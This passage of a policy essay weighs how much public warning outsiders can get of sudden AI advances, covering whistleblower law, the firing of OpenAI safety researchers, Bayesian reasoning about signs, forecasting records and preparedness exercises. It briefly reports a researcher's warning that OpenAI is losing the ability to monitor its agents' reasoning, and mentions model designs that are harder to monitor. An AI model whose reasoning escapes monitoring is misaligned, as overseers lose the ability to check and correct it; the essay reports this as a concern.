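SB 53 protects only some disclosures. It bars retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not protect reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. An employee who disclosed a large jump in capability simply because they thought the public should know would probably not be protected.

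A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky even authorised contact with outsiders can seem to staff. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

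Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the case involved more than sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the researchers warn in an open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". If so, embedded evaluators will also learn less, because they depend partly on conversations with staff.

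The three researchers made alarming public statements but revealed little about what AI models could do. Korbak warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent, and Wang said that rushing towards AI that improves itself was dangerous. None of them gave a test score or described what an unreleased model could do. They also denied being the source of a press report about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

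Many people might talk. Wang was one of 1,386 signatories of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of employees at frontier companies. That implies about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, though presumably far fewer have seen the best internal models. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that having many insiders doesn't guarantee disclosure.

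### Public and confidential warning

Much of this information reaches governments, company boards or evaluators but not the public. It may still help guard against strategic surprise, because officials are the people who most need to be prepared. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government. Apollo Research has proposed that developers also tell selected government bodies about early components of dangerous capabilities, which could give officials strategic warning before the full capability exists.

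But confidential reports lack some of the advantages that attracted reformers to open sources. An ally can't check them independently, and outside specialists can't correct them as they corrected the claim that China had 3,000 warheads. Officials who receive only a summary may be no better able to find its errors.

Such information counts as open source if it is published, even if the law forced the company to disclose it. Data centre operators are legally required to apply for air-quality permits, for example, and analysts rightly treat the published documents as open sources. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish also qualify. The confidential quarterly summaries do not, so an analyst who relies on them is using privileged access. Reformists could still welcome that access as a better source, but it is a different remedy from the open-source analysis that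 found the silos.

Anyone can read METR's published reports, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see, much as Korda has to decide whether to trust the Pentagon about missiles in China's silos. Several newspapers covered METR's study of Anthropic, but together they count as one source.

California and New York cannot easily enforce their laws against a foreign developer with no presence in the state. The EU's rules cover foreign companies, but only if they market a model in Europe. All of these laws also rely on thresholds of training compute, which an efficient developer can stay below. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties and about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Even if a Californian company had built V3, training it would not have triggered the state's reporting duties.

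## Judging how much warning open sources can give

Outsiders can date the start of a data centre, check a published proof and sometimes learn within weeks that an unreleased model exists. Whether any of this amounts to a warning depends on what they want to be warned about. An analyst can work it out for one surprise at a time, in five steps:

1. Name the surprise, including who was unprepared and for what.
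2. List the public traces that existed beforehand.
3. Date each trace from the day an outsider could first have read it.
4. Ask how well the traces separated a coming jump from ordinary progress.
5. Ask whether anyone who could have responded did so.

A judgment about warning needs to specify the kind of surprise, because evidence that would warn of one kind may be useless for another. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, that a technology can catch decision-makers unprepared by its emergence, timing, application, spread or consequences. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans knew such a launch was possible but had not expected the Soviets to do it first. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, was a surprise of timing, because American intelligence had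 expected it years later.

The list of traces should include those that pointed to other outcomes, and the analyst should check how often the same traces appeared when nothing followed. Otherwise, hindsight can make the traces look more predictive than they were. The date each trace became public also matters, because a trace that only insiders could see gave outsiders no warning.

Even a perfect set of traces would not guarantee a successful warning. Ikani judges warnings by whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and how receptive those people were. She treats each of these as a matter of degree, so a warning can do well on one and badly on another.

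### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer will make a sudden jump in capability within a year, and then sees a sign. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(jump | sign) = P(jump) × P(sign | jump) ÷ [P(jump) × P(sign | jump) + P(no jump) × P(sign | no jump)]

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Distinctive sign | Ordinary sign |
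|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it if a jump is coming | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of seeing it if no jump is coming | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| In 1,000 cases, jumps with the sign | 90 | 90 |
| In 1,000 cases, false alarms | 9 | 720 |
| Probability of a jump after seeing the sign | 91% | 11% |
| Probability of a jump if the sign is absent | 1% | 5% |

Both signs come before 90 percent of jumps, so someone who studied only past jumps would think them equally good, even though the ordinary sign hardly changes the estimate.

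A silo field is close to the distinctive sign, because hundreds of domes in regular rows have few other explanations. A new data centre is closer to the ordinary sign, because computing grows fast and developers build data centres even in years without a sudden jump in capabilities. The absence of a data centre is a little more informative, since a developer with few chips is unlikely to take the lead.

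Collecting more ordinary signs doesn't help much. Each one multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so it would take 19 independent signs to raise the probability from 10 percent to 50 percent. The permit, the substation and the cooling units at one site all follow from a single decision to build, so together they count for little more than one sign.

Some signs provide moderate evidence. If a leak is three times as likely before a jump in capabilities as at other times, one leak raises the estimated chance of a jump from 10 percent to 25 percent, and a second, independent leak raises it to 50 percent.

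There are too few known past jumps in AI to measure these likelihoods well, but Ho and colleagues' simulated test for faster progress gives a rough figure for one sign, with a false-alarm rate of 38 percent. Even if the test caught every real doubling in pace, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of a doubling from 10 percent to only about 23 percent.

### Five kinds of AI surprise

The usefulness of open sources varies a good deal with the kind of surprise:

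| Surprise | Public traces | Notice | How well the traces separate it from ordinary progress | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump from scale | Data centres, permits, power connections | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt | Poorly, though they help rule out developers without enough chips | US controls on chip exports |
| A jump from new methods | Papers, hiring, leaks, then the first model to use the method | None to several months | Poorly before the first such model, much better afterwards | Slow: officials largely missed DeepSeek's papers |
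| Hidden internal use | Company statements, leaks, published proofs, accidents | Usually none, because use has already begun | Well for the model's existence, poorly for its ability | Confidential reports in California, embedded evaluators |
| A foreign rival catching up | Papers, downloadable models, test scores | Months | Fairly well for the direction, poorly for the date | Late, according to press reports |
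| Spread of a known capability | Falling prices, the usual delay before open models catch up | About 4 to 8 months | Well | A joint warning by five countries' cyber agencies |

The entries are judgements, and the first row is the most open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that the United States could not keep a project to build superintelligence secret. The project would need so much computing that adversaries monitoring energy use would notice, and they would also be tracking the movements of leading researchers. This argument is persuasive for a project that starts from nothing, as the Manhattan Project did. But American developers already run enormous sites for ordinary business. They could begin the project on their existing chips, and their energy use might not change much.

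New methods produced a jump in AI capability in late 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2 percent to 25 percent within months of the benchmark's release that November. Outsiders had learned little more than a name from the leak about Q* a year earlier. The release of o1 in September 2024 was a much better warning, and gave analysts who understood it about three months' notice.

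The spread of a known capability is the easiest development to foresee. Once one model has shown an ability, analysts know that it is possible and have a record of how long other developers usually take to match it. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that open models have trailed those of the largest companies by six to eight months since language models became popular, while recent estimates are nearer four. On either figure, a restricted ability will probably be widely available within a year.

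### When forecasters had the data

The orthodox school would reply that people misread evidence even when all of it is public. Published AI benchmark scores allow a fairly direct test of this claim because anyone can compare them with earlier forecasts.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and it rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Some of the 169 participants were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

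Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what later happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
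| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Assigning a 25 percent probability to an event that then happens is a small error. Underestimating all four results looks more systematic, although the results are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The participants were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were at least 32 times too high.

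Across all 38 questions, individual participants were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the formula. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favoured the formula. Even so, this is good evidence for the orthodox school, since extending a trend requires only public data and no special judgement.

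However, some of what the participants missed was not public. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament. Its staff could presumably have made better forecasts for MMLU that autumn than anyone who had seen only released models.

The same problem affects a mid-2022 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that the experts thought a model that could write a high-school history essay was years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months. If the Anthropic employee quoted by Stix and colleagues was right, Anthropic already had a model as capable as ChatGPT when the experts answered, so the ability they were forecasting may already have existed.

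Later surveys show both difficulties. The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result suggests less than five years of progress in a few weeks. According to a comment below the article, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

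In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The best model at the start could do tasks of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. METR had evaluated an early version of the model in March. Much of the progress the experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey opened, but they could not yet see METR's result.

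The 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 did better at forecasting the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were too optimistic about AI's ability to fix real software faults, predicting 88 percent when the result was 80.9 percent.

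The participants were volunteers, recruited mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later were about as accurate, so the group's accuracy probably didn't come from expecting fast progress in a year that turned out to be fast. A more likely explanation is that many of them had seen o3's scores, which the organisers added to the survey a few weeks after it opened. Once a new method is visible, people seem able to work out roughly where it will lead on a benchmark.

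The group's largest benchmark error was on professional cybersecurity competitions, where it forecast 62 percent and the best model reached 82 percent. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low partly because participants expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in such a sensitive field.

The forecasters predicted the consequences of AI less well than its test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Strategic surprise comes from the consequences of a capability, so predicting test scores well only partly protects against it. METR (2025) found that experts also disagreed about how to interpret measurements of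 AI doing AI research. Some thought that automating this work would transform the economy, while others doubted it.

### The surprise of June 2026

Intelligence agencies have secret sources as well as public ones, but they too may have underestimated AI progress. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated" to the leading American models. That week, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

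Much of the evidence about foreign models was public. On a leaderboard from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and cost about a fifth as much to run. Japan's Sakana AI claimed that its Fugu Ultra system, which switches between models that others have already released, could match Mythos. An analyst who counted every chip in Japan could have missed Fugu Ultra, because it did not require a new frontier model.

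Axios's report is weak evidence about why the agencies were surprised, because it doesn't state what they had expected or when. Readers can't tell whether the agencies lacked information or misjudged what they had. Z.ai's scores were public, which suggests misjudgement. But some of China's progress may have come from distillation, which outsiders can hardly observe. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Until then, the best evidence was presumably in Anthropic's own records. American agencies published a warning about the practice on 8 September (NSA, 2026), although they may have known about it much earlier.

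The Five Eyes statement is also evidence that open sources can give warning. CyberScoop notes that the statement cites no secret evidence and that its reasoning largely matches what public experts had been saying for months. Someone who read those experts could have given officials much the same strategic warning earlier. But neither the experts nor the agencies gave tactical warning of a particular attack.

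### How badly low visibility hurts

Open sources give the least warning when a developer keeps a better model for its own work. If that model is making AI research much faster, the important change is already under way before outsiders hear of it. The progress of a rival state's developers is even harder to judge. The security specialist Alex Stamos told Axios that Chinese developers may well "have things privately that are really, really good". He may be right, but he is guessing, and outsiders have no good way to test the claim.

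For other surprises, low visibility only shortens the warning. Outsiders had firm evidence of GPT-6 Astra four weeks before its launch, and they usually get several months' notice that a known capability will spread. By comparison, they found the Yumen missile silos while years of work remained.

Whether short notice is enough depends on how long the response takes. An organisation can install an urgent software update in days or weeks, so a month's notice may be plenty. Replacing unsupported systems in a hospital or a power company can take years, so a few months' warning is too short, even if it is accurate and everyone believes it.

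There is also a good case that a lack of data was never the main constraint. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute American policymakers' surprise over DeepSeek to too little contact between officials and the researchers who had been following China's progress. They think a technology's emergence is now "less likely" to come as a surprise because so much innovation happens in the open. In their view, papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning, and the hard part is deciding which developments matter. The greater danger is that people will use a technology in ways nobody expected.

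This is convincing for AI as a whole. Officials will not be surprised again that language models exist, and Fugu Ultra is a good example of an unexpected use. It is less convincing at the frontier, where the leading American developers no longer publish most of their methods and the surprise is likely to be about how capable a model is and when it arrives. Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves treat timing as a separate source of surprise. More contact between officials and researchers would have helped with DeepSeek, which published its methods, but it would help less with a company whose researchers are not allowed to discuss their work.

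The forecasting results don't settle the dispute. Experts misread trends that anyone could have extended, as Betts would expect, but some of their worst misses involved models they could not yet see. Missing data also makes misreading easier. If the only evidence is a leak and a few selected test results, officials who expect slow progress can explain all of it away, which would be harder to do with independent test scores.

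Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using AI to sort through public material and generate scenarios. This should at least save time, but it would not supply the facts that companies withhold. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, an article in *International Security*, lists further obstacles to using AI this way, including corrupted data and adversaries' systems that deliberately mislead the AI.

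### Preparing without a precise warning

Several authors at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argue for preparing without waiting for a precise warning. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that American leaders could have foreseen many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly had no plans for the hardest forms these might take and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd think nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, so they want leaders ready to change strategy whether they expect much from AI or little.

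*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a similar idea. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course AI takes, by making the systems around AI more resilient and keeping as many options open as possible. It is not meant to win a race to advanced AI or to slow one down.

A simple rule used in weather forecasting shows when this makes sense. A precaution is worth taking if:

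probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI-driven cyberattack would cost a country $100 million and that either of two precautions would prevent the loss. The first costs $5 million, so it is worth taking if the probability of an attack is above 5 percent. The second costs $50 million, so it is worth taking only above 50 percent. An official who starts from an estimate of 10 percent should take the first precaution without waiting for a sign. Seeing a new data centre would raise the estimate to 11 percent, which changes neither decision. Seeing the distinctive sign would raise it to 91 percent, which justifies the second precaution as well.

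Better warning therefore matters most for expensive measures, since cheap ones can be justified without it, especially if they are useful anyway. The Five Eyes agencies recommended measures of this kind in June 2026: disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing updates faster, replacing unsupported equipment, restricting access and rehearsing the response to an attack. NSA quotes the agencies as saying that "these actions are not new". The measures all protect against ordinary hackers too, so an organisation that followed the advice would not have wasted its money if the forecast proved wrong.

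Preparation can be neglected just as warnings can, though. CyberScoop observes that the recommended guidance has been largely the same for decades, yet the agencies still listed slow updates and unsupported systems among the main weaknesses. Anyone who hopes that preparation will avoid the orthodox school's problem has to explain why leaders who disregard warnings would pay for precautions.

Exercises are one attempt to overcome this. RAND's "Day After" series presents participants with an imagined AI crisis, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In another exercise, participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite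 Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members.

These exercises show what officials think they would need, but not whether they would cope better in a real crisis. Participants also asked for rapid analysis, which matters because a government with good plans still has to recognise what is happening before it can choose among them. To do that, it will need some of the information that AI developers now keep to themselves.

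Plans also require some prediction, since no government can rehearse everything. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Many experts consider these a matter of time, so agencies can start working out which secrets they would expose. It is less clear which AI crisis to rehearse. Open sources can help even when they can't provide a date for a crisis, for example by showing which capabilities already exist and how quickly they usually spread.

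Inquiries after a surprise tend to focus on why nobody gave a warning, which lets policymakers escape blame for their own inaction. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose that inquiries also ask why leaders did not heed the warnings they received, why no contingency plan existed and what harm the lack of preparation caused.
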